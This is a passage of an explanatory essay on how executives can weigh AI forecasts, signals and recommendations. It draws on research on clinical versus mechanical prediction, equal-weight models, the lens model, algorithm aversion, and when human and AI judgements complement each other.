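# How executives should use AI predictions and recommendations in their decisions

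## What an AI system gives an executive and what a decision needs

AI decision support is software that analyses data or text to help people make a choice, or occasionally to make it for them. Meyer recounts in *Doing AI* (2024) that many people in the 1960s hoped operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, would replace managers' fallible choices with scientific ones, but that practitioners were losing interest by the 1980s. Current systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data, and more recently large language models, which compose text in reply to a request. Executives in companies, governments and armed forces now receive forecasts, alerts and written advice from both. Someone must then decide how to commit money or people, and informed observers disagree about how the output should inform that decision.

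### Executive and operational decisions

An executive decision is a choice that commits an organisation's resources or policy and is often hard to undo. Whoever makes it has the authority to do so. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, notes that a board can hold this authority jointly, and that people without it can still do part of the thinking behind a decision.

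A bank makes an operational decision each time it approves or refuses a card payment, and it makes a great many of these every day. Its directors make an executive decision when they choose how much fraud to accept in order to avoid turning away honest customers. Machine learning suits the payment decisions very well because the bank has a huge number of past cases, it soon learns whether most of them were fraudulent, and everyone there agrees that fraud is bad.

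The directors have much less evidence to work with. *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, by March, Sproull and Tamuz, examines organisations that must learn from infrequent events while also agreeing on what those events meant. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Executive Decision Making?* describes the difficulty as the ratio of similar past decisions to the factors that might have affected them. For executives that ratio can be tiny, and a company can't try both options under the same conditions and compare the results. The article predates today's language models, which draw on a great deal of general text and can answer a question without the firm's own history. But executives still have no run of comparable cases against which to check the answers.

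Feedback is also slow. It may take five years to learn whether entering a new market has worked, and even then one result is weak evidence, since ventures with a true 70% chance of success fail three times in ten. The people involved also don't always want the same thing. For example, a sales director may want growth while the finance director wants a safe balance sheet.

Strategic decisions are best known for their high stakes. The textbook section *2.5 Defining Strategic Decisions* quotes a 1976 definition by Mintzberg and colleagues, which calls a decision strategic if it is important in terms of the actions, resources or precedents involved, but objects that importance is subjective unless someone spells it out. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) focuses instead on whether a decision is interdependent with other current decisions, the moves of other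 economic actors, and later choices. This is probably the more useful test for anyone holding a forecast, because past data can mislead when rivals react to what the company does.

### Predictions, signals and recommendations

A prediction is a model's estimate of an unknown fact or future outcome. A retailer's model might estimate a 70% chance that demand will exceed 100,000 units. Before placing an order, the retailer also needs to know what unsold stock and empty shelves would cost. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from search engine queries. Meyer reports that it did quite well at first but later greatly overestimated cases. An official using it to order vaccine would have needed to work out how much to order and whether the estimates could still be trusted.

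A signal, such as an alert or a risk score, draws attention to something without predicting what will happen or recommending what to do. For example, a bank's software may flag a payment as unusual, or a child-welfare agency's software may give a family's file a high score. Somebody then has to find out what prompted the flag or score and choose a response. Executives can easily miss the earlier decision of where to set the threshold for an alert. The threshold determines how many false alarms staff will chase for each real case they catch, and if nobody in the organisation sets it, the vendor's default will apply.

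A recommendation names an action, so it depends on a goal, a set of options and a judgement about trade-offs. Software that recommends closing a manufacturer's plant includes some figure, perhaps zero, for the effect on the town. Meyer cites research in which algorithms supporting bail decisions offered large reductions in either crime or jailing rates. Much the same predictions can serve either aim, so advice to detain a particular defendant already reflects somebody's view of how much jail a given reduction in crime is worth. Before accepting or rejecting a recommendation, the executive has to work out the goal, options and trade-offs behind it and ask whether the organisation would have chosen them.

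### Understanding

None of these outputs is the same as understanding the situation. Understanding here means knowing what the outcome depends on well enough to answer "what if" questions and to know when the model would fail.

The first half of that definition comes from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, without knowing why or when it will stop. On most accounts, understanding means grasping connections. A mechanic who understands engines can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others, even in an engine she has never seen. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Páez applies the idea to machine learning and adds that predicting the effects of a change draws on wider knowledge. Someone with no basic grasp of how the atmosphere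 behaves cannot say what would happen to global temperatures if conditions changed. An executive who understands a market can say roughly what follows if the main rival cuts its price by a tenth, or if the regulator delays the licence for a year.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formally distinguish three things a person can understand: the task, which is the true relation between the facts of a case and its outcome; the model, which is the relation the system has learned; and the model's errors, which occur where the two relations differ. A person can become good at guessing the model's output without understanding the task or the errors. Chen and colleagues show that an explanation derived from the model can improve a person's understanding of the model, but cannot improve their understanding of the task or the errors without assumptions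 about the person's own relevant intuitions. Their framework concerns classification, where each case has a right answer, so it applies to a decision such as entering a market only by analogy. Still, it suggests that executives have to combine the explanation with knowledge of the business, either their own or their staff's.

An executive does not necessarily need to know how the model works inside. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that an opaque model can still yield understanding if enough evidence connects it to the world. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows how individual preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods. The model does not explain why a real city is segregated until someone finds evidence that the mechanism operates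 there. A simplified stand-in for a complex system can also help. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) say that such stand-ins can teach trained professionals to predict what the system will decide and how it might break, though they note that a stand-in is only an approximation.

Feeling that one understands something is poor evidence that one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the psychologist Frank Keil's work on illusions of understanding. People think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, for example, but are often badly wrong. Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Some hold that each person has to grasp it for themselves. Others point out that the single word "traffic" is enough to explain why a colleague is late, if the listener already has the right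 background. If the second group is right, a two-page briefing can give real understanding to a director who knows the industry but very little to one who does not, and both may leave the meeting equally confident.

### Prediction and judgement

Knowing exactly what will happen doesn't settle how much each outcome matters. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds an economic theory on this distinction. In the textbook problem, a decision maker picks an action *x* without knowing the state of the world θ and receives a payoff *u*(*x*, θ). A prediction sharpens the probabilities of the states, and the decision maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Textbooks assume that the decision maker already knows *u*. The paper drops that assumption and uses "judgement" for the effort of finding out what *u* is.

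Card payments show why someone has to judge how much each outcome matters. If a bank knew for certain which payments were fraudulent, it would only need to know that approving an honest payment is better than refusing it, and that the reverse is true for a fraudulent one. When the bank is uncertain, it also needs to know how much better, so it has to weigh embarrassing a good customer at a till against absorbing a theft. The same holds in medicine. An AI system may estimate that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant, and a very small chance of not being real. Someone still has to judge how good or bad it would be to do a biopsy, or to do nothing, in each of those cases.

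This use of "judgement" is narrower than is common in management writing. Hill, for example, uses the word for a whole appraisal of what is happening, what matters and what to do. The 2019 theory also reserves judgement for humans, on the assumption that an AI has no way to work out a human's payoffs beyond rudimentary experiments. That assumption has dated. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by the same three economists, describes generative AI as providing aspects of judgement too. Their earlier paper *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) tied judgement to objectives that nobody can describe in code, which implies that a firm able to write its objectives down could hand over more of the decision. Estimating outcomes and valuing them remain separate tasks, but who or what should do the valuing is less settled than the original theory suggested.

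### A market-entry decision

Suppose a company is considering a new national market. Its model gives a 70% chance that the entry succeeds. Success would gain $30m, failure would lose $40m, and staying out counts as zero. The expected value of going in is

0.7 × $30m − 0.3 × $40m = $21m − $12m = +$9m.

At the break-even probability *p*, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so 30*p* = 40(1 − *p*) and *p* = 40/70, or about 57%. The forecast is about 13 percentage points higher, so a company that cares only about the average result should enter.

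But only the 70% came from the model. If the finance director thinks that a public failure would also hurt sales at home, and puts the loss at $70m, the break-even probability rises to 70/100. This equals the forecast, so the expected value of entering falls to zero. With any larger loss, staying out has the higher expected value, even though the prediction hasn't changed. A firm that a $40m loss would bankrupt might reasonably refuse even the original gamble, despite its positive expected value.

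The 70% also depends on assumptions. Somebody decided what counts as success and by what date, how many years of data and which regions to include, and which cases to exclude as outliers. Meyer observes that analysts often leave such choices unstated. These choices can change the answer. In one study he describes, 29 teams received identical data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About two-thirds found a significant effect in the expected direction, and the rest did not. An executive who receives a single forecast from one team can't see how much the answer would vary between teams.

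The number also doesn't show what causes success. The model may have learned that past entries went well in countries where many people own smartphones. That could be because customers order by phone, or because those countries were richer. Both explanations support the same 70% as long as the new market resembles the old ones. But they lead to different predictions for a poor country where many people own smartphones, and to different ways the company could improve its odds.

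The calculation also compares only the two options put into it, entering now and staying out. A third might be a trial that revealed, before the company committed itself, whether the full entry would succeed. The company would then enter only in the 70% of cases where it would succeed, for an expected $21m. That is $12m more than the better of the original options, so the company should be willing to pay up to $12m for the trial. No real pilot is that informative, but even a mediocre one might be better than either. Agrawal and colleagues call the skill of spotting such options "opportunity judgment" and distinguish it from valuing outcomes. In their model, a better tool always raises the value of this skill, but only sometimes raises the value of skill at choosing the right action once the state of the world is known.

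Finally, a decision has different payoffs for different people. Thirty million dollars for shareholders may come with a factory closure at home, and the calculation leaves out what the entry could do to the career of the manager who sponsored it. Hill asks whose objectives define an AI-assisted evaluation and who can challenge its premises. These questions are harder for a ministry, because there is no agreed way to weigh lives, liberty and public money against one another.

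### Statistical models and language models

The 70% in this example could have come from either of two different sources. One is a statistical model trained on past market entries. Such a model tends to err when the past cases were unrepresentative or when conditions have changed since, as happened with Google Flu Trends. Its builders can estimate how often it errs by testing it on cases they held back from training. With few past entries the estimate will be rough, but the kind of check to ask for is well known.

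The other source is a language model asked for advice. It can write a fluent memorandum with a percentage in it, but unless it has run a calculation or consulted a tested model, the figure may have no track record behind it. It can also make facts up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects this to how developers test such systems. If a test rewards only correct answers, a guess can never score worse than an admission of ignorance. The paper also uses the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. It treats that share as an estimate of how much the model has never seen, a method that follows an estimator of Alan Turing's. The licensing rules of a small country, or the market share of a private local competitor, may well be this rare in the training data. The memorandum could therefore be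 least reliable on the details that matter most to the entry, with no change in tone to show where.

It will also come with reasons, which a bare forecast does not. When the reasons are sound, this is an advantage because an executive can question them, but it also makes the output easier to mistake for understanding. Many organisations will face both sorts of error at once, in the arrangement Hill describes, where one model produces a forecast, another system turns it into a narrative, and a committee approves the spending based on the final synthesis.

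### Four views

There are four main views of how AI outputs should be used in a decision. The first is that the model should decide wherever its record is better than that of the people who would otherwise choose. The second is that the AI should advise and a human who understands the situation should choose. The third is that the AI should give evidence for and against each option but no recommendation. The fourth, which includes Hill's work, is that the organisation's procedure matters most, because assumptions and doubts can get lost between analysis and approval even when everyone involved is competent. Supporters of these views disagree about whether an accurate prediction tells an executive what to do, and whether giving a human the final say makes the model's results better or worse. They also disagree about whether executives notice when an output is wrong, and whether advice reaches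 them with its caveats intact and without being slanted towards what they hoped to hear. Finally, they disagree about whether any design of screen or meeting reliably improves judgement.

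## The view that the model should decide where its record is better

Supporters of this view would let the model decide wherever its past predictions have been more accurate than those of the people who would otherwise decide. The argument long predates today's AI and began among psychologists who wanted to know whether experts or formulas better predicted what would happen to patients, students and prisoners. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the two methods clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, people reach a conclusion by thinking about the evidence and perhaps discussing it. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the evidence into a prediction, and anyone who applies it gets the same answer. A machine-learning model is mechanical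 in this sense, while a board discussing a forecast is using the clinical method.

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in the records of each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1954 Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* brought together about 20 such studies, and the statistical method did at least as well as clinical judgment in all of them.

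### How often the formula wins

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the later research on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. In a more detailed account of the same project, Grove and Meehl credited a study to one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. Mechanical predictions did better in 64 of the 136 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied.

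When people and the formula tie, it may still make sense to use the formula, because meetings are expensive. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. In most of the studies, people had the advantage of seeing all the formula's data and more. Their training and experience made little difference to how well they did against it. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts reliably do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

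Most of this evidence comes from medicine, psychology, education and prisons, although some of the studies covered bankruptcies. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, warn that the evidence may not apply to things like stock prices. The studies also needed an outcome that could be scored, and many executive decisions don't have one for years.

### Why a simple rule can beat the expert it copies

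In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did.

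The exact weights often matter little. Dawes found that an admissions committee's scores for graduate students at the University of Oregon had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, though only 23 of the 111 students could be used for that comparison. A regression, which estimates weights from past cases, had a correlation of 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. Putting test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48. Dawes says the method comes down to knowing which variables to look at and how to add them. His explanation for the result is that regression weights are unstable in small samples, and it may take 15 or 20 cases per factor before they beat equal weights.

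Equal weighting should interest executives, who rarely have hundreds of cases to fit weights to. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes a passage in which Daniel Kahneman presented the idea to a wider audience. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's example of predicting whether a couple are happy from whether they have sex more often than they argue. Equal weighting is still a fallback, because in Grove and Meehl's data formulas with fitted weights did best and plain sums of raw scores did less well.

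More surprisingly, a formula can beat an expert even when it is built only from that expert's judgements. In a method psychologists call bootstrapping, researchers fit a linear formula to predict an expert's past judgements, then use it in the expert's place. The formula is fitted without the true outcomes, so it isn't obvious how it could do better than the person it copies.

The lens model, a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows how. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give its equation as

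*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *r*ₐ is the judge's achievement, meaning the correlation between the judgements and what happened. *R*ₑ measures how well a linear formula can predict the outcome from a given set of facts. *R*ₛ measures how well a linear formula can predict the judgements from the same facts, and so how consistently the judge uses them. *G* is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas, which is high when the judge gives each fact roughly the weight it deserves. *C* is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and judgements that the formulas don't predict. It will be positive if, say, the judge knows something relevant that isn't among those facts.

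Suppose a marketing director predicts how well new products will sell. She weights the facts well (*G* = 0.9), the market is fairly predictable from them (*R*ₑ = 0.7), she is fairly consistent (*R*ₛ = 0.7), and she has no useful knowledge beyond them (*C* = 0). Her achievement is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44.

A formula that copies her uses the same weights every time, so *R*ₛ rises to 1 and the result is

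0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

The copy uses no information that she lacks. It only removes the variation caused by things like her tiredness or the last product she looked at. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that title. A formula fitted to real sales would do a little better still, at 0.70.

With these figures, the second term of the equation is 0.51 × *C*, so she would need a *C* of about 0.37 to match her own copy. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 task settings from 78 papers and found an average *C* of only 0.05. Average achievement was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their copies. But *C* averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find the facts themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. An executive who spends her week talking to customers may well have more to add than somebody reading a table in a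 laboratory.

The gains in business look smaller. Kaufmann and Wittmann list ten results for business tasks, and the copy did better in eight of them, but never by more than 0.09. It beat executives and sales staff by 0.07 at predicting advertising sales for *Time* magazine. Managers beat their copies by 0.08 at predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed. In another study, discussed by Dawes, 43 bank loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly and their copies 72%, although a reanalysis that rescaled the data reversed the result for most officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. So copying an expert improves business predictions modestly at best, and a simple rule tied to the outcome may improve them much more.

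### What executives still decide

Executives still choose the goal when they let the model decide. In the market-entry example, the directors would set the payoffs and commit beforehand to the 57% threshold that follows from them. The forecast would then determine whether the company enters the market.

Dawes describes a public decision that separated the two tasks in much this way. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets for their handguns, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Politicians and campaigners were arguing about particular bullets, so they were acting as amateur ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what they cared about, which was stopping power (the ability to stop someone from firing back), the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet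 on these three criteria without being asked which one the city should buy. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The city council accepted the winning bullet, which had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

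Executives would also choose which model to use, what outcome it should predict, and where it should not apply. This view relies on one of Meyer's four rules for dividing work between people and machines, which is to give each task to whichever does it best. The law can override that rule. For instance, Meyer notes that European data protection law limits purely algorithmic decisions about important aspects of people's lives.

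Grove and Meehl think that people worry too much about whether a model built elsewhere will work in a new setting. If a formula has been 20% more accurate than experts in several places, it could lose half of that advantage in a new one and still be more accurate than the experts. They recommend having somebody tally its hits and misses locally, which takes little effort when the decisions are frequent. Their argument is weaker if a market has changed fundamentally since the data were collected, because the formula may then lose much more than half of its advantage.

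### Broken legs and the rationing of overrides

Supporters of this view allow exceptions. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. A researcher who then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast should ignore the formula. Facts like this are each too rare to build into a model, but they can't be dismissed because there are so many of them.

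Grove and Meehl argue that experts claim to see broken legs far too often. If an expert were right in most of the cases where the expert and a formula predict opposite outcomes, the expert would also be more accurate overall, since the two agree everywhere else. The studies seldom find that experts are more accurate, so experts' departures from the formula must usually be mistakes. Grove and Meehl then qualify this argument. Many disagreements come only from weighting the ordinary facts inconsistently. Good overrides could be hidden among these, and banning all overrides might then make experts even less accurate. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the good overrides from these inconsistencies, and they concluded that experts should override a formula occasionally, but only when the case is very clear.

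The hip cast is clear because anyone can verify it and everyone knows how it limits movement. For the company entering a new market, a law passed last week banning foreign ownership would be similarly clear. A director's impression that the local partner was evasive at dinner would not meet that standard, though it might be a good reason to investigate the partner.

To put this into practice, a company might allow each manager a small number of overrides a year, so that using one on a hunch leaves fewer for a real emergency. Before the outcome is known, the manager would write down the model's prediction, the fact that justifies departing from it, how somebody verified that fact, and why the model could not have taken it into account. Another person would later score the model's prediction and the manager's. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions and managers override the model in 40. If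 the managers turn out to be right in 15 of those cases and the model in 25, the overrides have led to ten fewer correct decisions. The lender then has some reason to tighten the rules, although with only 40 cases the difference could easily be luck.

This kind of log can't include every outcome, because when a manager overrides the model to refuse a loan, nobody finds out whether the customer would have repaid it. Dawes describes a related problem, in which a judgement helps to make itself true. For example, a waiter who expects a poor tip gives worse service and gets one. A lender that can bear the losses could deal with the first problem by granting a random sample of the loans its managers want to refuse, but an executive could hardly make a random sample of the acquisitions they want to reject.

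### Algorithm aversion

People often refuse to use a model even when its record is better, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to Hill, Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Supporters of letting the model decide regard this as their main practical obstacle, because every useful model will make visible mistakes. They argue that the fair comparison is with the mistakes people would have made without the model.

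Dawes saw people reject formulas for their errors long before this problem had its current name. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though no one he knew of had ever found a clinician who did better. In another case, an admissions formula had a correlation of 0.4 with students' later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee, but a university dean dismissed it, saying "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation in students' performance was better than explaining 4%. He thought the dean was assuming that somebody could predict the rest, when much of it might be chance.

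Memory makes this worse, because people easily recall the time they were right and the formula was wrong. As a remedy, Dawes suggested that clinicians record their own predictions in advance, so that their failures would be just as easy to find.

Not everyone is averse to algorithms, however. Hill and Meyer both cite 2019 work by Logg and colleagues in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Some refusals to use a model are also reasonable. Meyer cites a review in which clinicians used decision support in an average of only 34.2% of the cases where they could have, but some of them may have been short of time or had a poor system. An error can also be evidence that conditions have changed. An official would have been right to abandon Google Flu Trends after it began to overestimate cases.

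### Decisions too rare to have a record

The main objection to this view is that a model can't have a record on decisions that a company makes once a decade. Part of the reply is that a single decision still has odds. Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator forcing a prisoner to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding one round and the other holding five. The choice of revolver matters even though the prisoner will play only once.

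The argument is convincing for the prisoner, who knows how many rounds are in each gun. A board usually has to estimate the odds from similar cases, and the estimate depends on which cases count as similar. Grove and Meehl accept that this is a real difficulty and illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. The figure for white men aged 75 rises when his heart valve problem is included, then falls when his daily five-mile walk is added. Ten yes-or-no factors would divide cases into 1,024 groups. An insurer may have enough customers to fill many of these, but a company with 40 past market entries would leave nearly all of them empty.

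Supporters can reply that a rare decision often has common parts. The company may never have entered this country, but regulators there have handled hundreds of licence applications, builders have finished many warehouses late or on time, and thousands of customers elsewhere have renewed or cancelled. Models could have a proper record of predicting each of these outcomes.

The company still has to combine the parts. Suppose the entry succeeds only if the licence arrives on time, the warehouse stays within budget and enough customers renew, and each has a 90% chance of happening. If the three are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If they always fail together, because a recession would cause all three problems, the chance is 90%. If no two ever fail together, it is 70%. With the original $40m loss, the company should enter in all three cases, since it needs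 only a 57% chance of success to break even. With the $70m loss it needs 70%, so the worst case leaves it exactly at break-even. Splitting the decision helps a good deal, because it replaces a vague question about a whole market with a narrower one about whether the three failures tend to happen together.

It works less well if an important part has no record, such as how the main rival will react. The directors would then have to supply their own estimate, and it would be sensible to enter it into the calculation openly and let a rule do the adding up. If they instead look at all the separate forecasts and form an overall impression, they are combining the forecasts by judgment, which Dawes found people do badly.

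Some people object that executives want to change the future, not just predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that choosing an action already involves predicting its effects. This is true, but a model that has only learned what tends to happen may poorly predict what would happen if the company intervened.

### Language models as judges of strategy

Language models seem to get round the shortage of cases because they need no history from the firm. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, tested this in two studies, each with 60 business models. The first study used business models generated by AI, and the second used ones that people had submitted to a competition. The researchers asked several language models to rank the business models, using various prompts and assigned roles, and compared the rankings with those of human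 experts. The AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers aggregated many of them, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

The lens model suggests why aggregation might help. A language model that gives different answers to the same question has a low *R*ₛ, like a tired executive. Averaging the answers removes much of that noise, but not a bias they all share. An executive who asks a chatbot only once whether a strategy is good is therefore using it in the least reliable way. Asking many times, with different wordings and different models, takes little time or money and is probably worth doing.

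*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* similarly finds that the language models it tested generated and evaluated strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Its evidence comes from a start-up accelerator and a competition.

But Doshi and colleagues compared the AI rankings with human rankings, which shows how far the AI agrees with experts, not whether it is right. Meehl argued that expert judgement is a poor standard when the real outcome is available. A language model that matched the experts perfectly would share all their mistakes. It might still be worth using because it is cheaper and faster, but this would not show that it should make the decision instead of them.

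To justify letting the model decide, a company would need a record of the model's forecasts checked against events. Testing the model on old cases is risky, because its training data may include how those ventures turned out. The company would do better to have the model forecast the outcomes of current projects, store its forecasts alongside those of the company's managers, and compare them when the results come in. The company would also have to note which version of the model made each forecast, since a vendor may replace the model before the first results arrive.

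## The view that AI should advise and an informed human should decide

On this view, a model should supply a forecast or recommendation, and an executive who understands the situation should make the choice. Its supporters can accept that formulas usually predict better than experts, because an executive who is less accurate than the model on average may still be right in some cases where the model is wrong. If she can tell which cases those are, she and the model together will do better than the model alone. Researchers call this synergy or complementarity. Augmentation is a weaker standard that only requires her to do better with the model than without it.

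### Why the two should err on different cases

The main reason to expect synergy is that the executive knows things nobody gave the model. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) lists such differences in information as a potential source of complementarity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who notices that a patient looks tired, while the AI draws on textbooks and a huge number of past records. Similarly, an executive may have heard that a local partner is about to lose its finance chief, while the model has learned from thousands of customer renewals she has never looked at.

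If this is right, a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it will be as an adviser. Amin and colleagues define the value *v* of some information as the most it could reduce the expected loss from a decision. The value that an AI signal *A* adds to what a human already knows, *H*, is then

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*).

A very accurate model that repeats what the executive already knows adds almost nothing, so a company might do better to buy a less accurate one built on data its managers never see.

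Having different information isn't enough to make a human and an algorithm more accurate together than either is alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, shows mathematically that error rates must vary from case to case. If the algorithm is more accurate on average, the human's judgement must also count for more in the cases where the algorithm does relatively badly.

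### A hundred decisions with two options

Suppose an executive and a model judge the same 100 decisions, each with two options, one of which turns out to be right. Both are right in 60 cases, only the model in 20, only the executive in 10, and neither in 10. The model alone would be right in 80 cases and the executive in 70.

They disagree in the 30 cases where only one of them is right. Let *a* be how often the executive yields when only the model is right, and *b* how often she holds firm when only she is right. If she never changes an answer on which they agree, the pair scores

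60 + 20*a* + 10*b*.

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, this is

60 + 16 + 6 = 82,

so the pair beats the model. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, it is

60 + 14 + 5 = 79,

and the company would have done better to let the model decide.

To beat the model, she has to keep more right answers of her own than she rejects of the model's, so 10*b* must be greater than 20(1 − *a*). *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the model is more accurate than the human and nobody overturns an answer on which they agree, the two together do better than either alone exactly when more than half of the human's overrides are right. The executive who scores 82 is right in six of her ten overrides, and the one who scores 79 is right in five of 11. Grove and Meehl thought that experts usually fail this test because they too often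 believe they have found a "broken leg", an exception that justifies overriding the model. Supporters of human choice think that an informed executive can pass it.

She can't raise the pair's score above 80 just by deciding how much to trust the model in general. If she yields in a random share *r* of the disagreements, then *a* = *r* and *b* = 1 − *r*, and the pair scores 70 + 10*r*, which is at most 80. To do better, she has to yield more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

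The test also gets harder as models improve. Suppose a new version is right in 90 cases, so both are right in 65, only the model is right in 25, and only the executive is right in 5. If *b* is still 0.6, she now has to yield in more than 88% of the cases where only the model is right, up from 70%.

In practice, *a* and *b* vary a lot. In the counts that Campagner and colleagues give for a study of knee scans, radiologists switched to the AI's answer in just 16% of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own in 91% of the cases where only they were right. The figures for endoscopists diagnosing bowel lesions from video clips were 77% and 64%. The endoscopists ended up more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, while the radiologists were less accurate than their AI.

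### Shared errors and shared evidence

The pair can beat the model only because the executive is right in ten cases that the model gets wrong. If their errors were independent, there would be 14 such cases (0.7 × 0.2 = 14%), so the example already assumes that their mistakes overlap more than they would by chance. If she were wrong every time the model was wrong, there would be no such cases, and the pair could never score more than 80.

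*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between them was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, but only 0.22 for forecasts of the results of social science experiments. The ForecastBench figure warrants some caution because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.51, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. People who know an industry well may share fewer of a model's errors.

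Byun and Wilder also asked the model to reason as a contrarian. This lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the experiments. On the experiments, it made the model less accurate by itself but slightly more useful when combined with the human forecasts, as we would expect from the argument about added value. Most of their other prompts made little difference.

Shared evidence can also mislead an executive who doesn't notice that her estimate and the model's are both based on it. Suppose she starts with even odds that a market entry will succeed, then reads a consultant's report that justifies odds of three to one, or 75%. The model also gives 75%, but only because someone fed it the same report. If she treats its forecast as independent confirmation, she will triple the odds again to nine to one and conclude that the chance is 90%, when it is still 75%. Psychologists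 call this correlation neglect, and an executive can guard against it by asking which sources went into a forecast before she reads it.

Amin and colleagues work out what follows if people always make this mistake. When the human and the AI share little evidence, the human still benefits from the AI's advice. When they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a stronger AI helps. When they share a lot, the organisation should move straight from human decisions to AI decisions, without a stage in which the AI advises the human. In all three cases, the AI eventually does better alone if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it. This result is theoretical, but supporters of human choice probably have to accept the general conclusion. Their case depends on executives continuing to have useful information that the model lacks, and learning to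 combine it with the model's advice.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

An executive relies appropriately on a model when she follows its correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Rejecting a correct output is underreliance, which lowers *a* in the example. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, which lowers *b*.

Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance on advice with a procedure called a judge-advisor system. A person, the judge, studies a case and records an answer, then sees the advice and can revise the answer. The researchers compare both answers and the advice with the truth. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether the advice changed the judge's mind or the judge would have given the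 same answer anyway.

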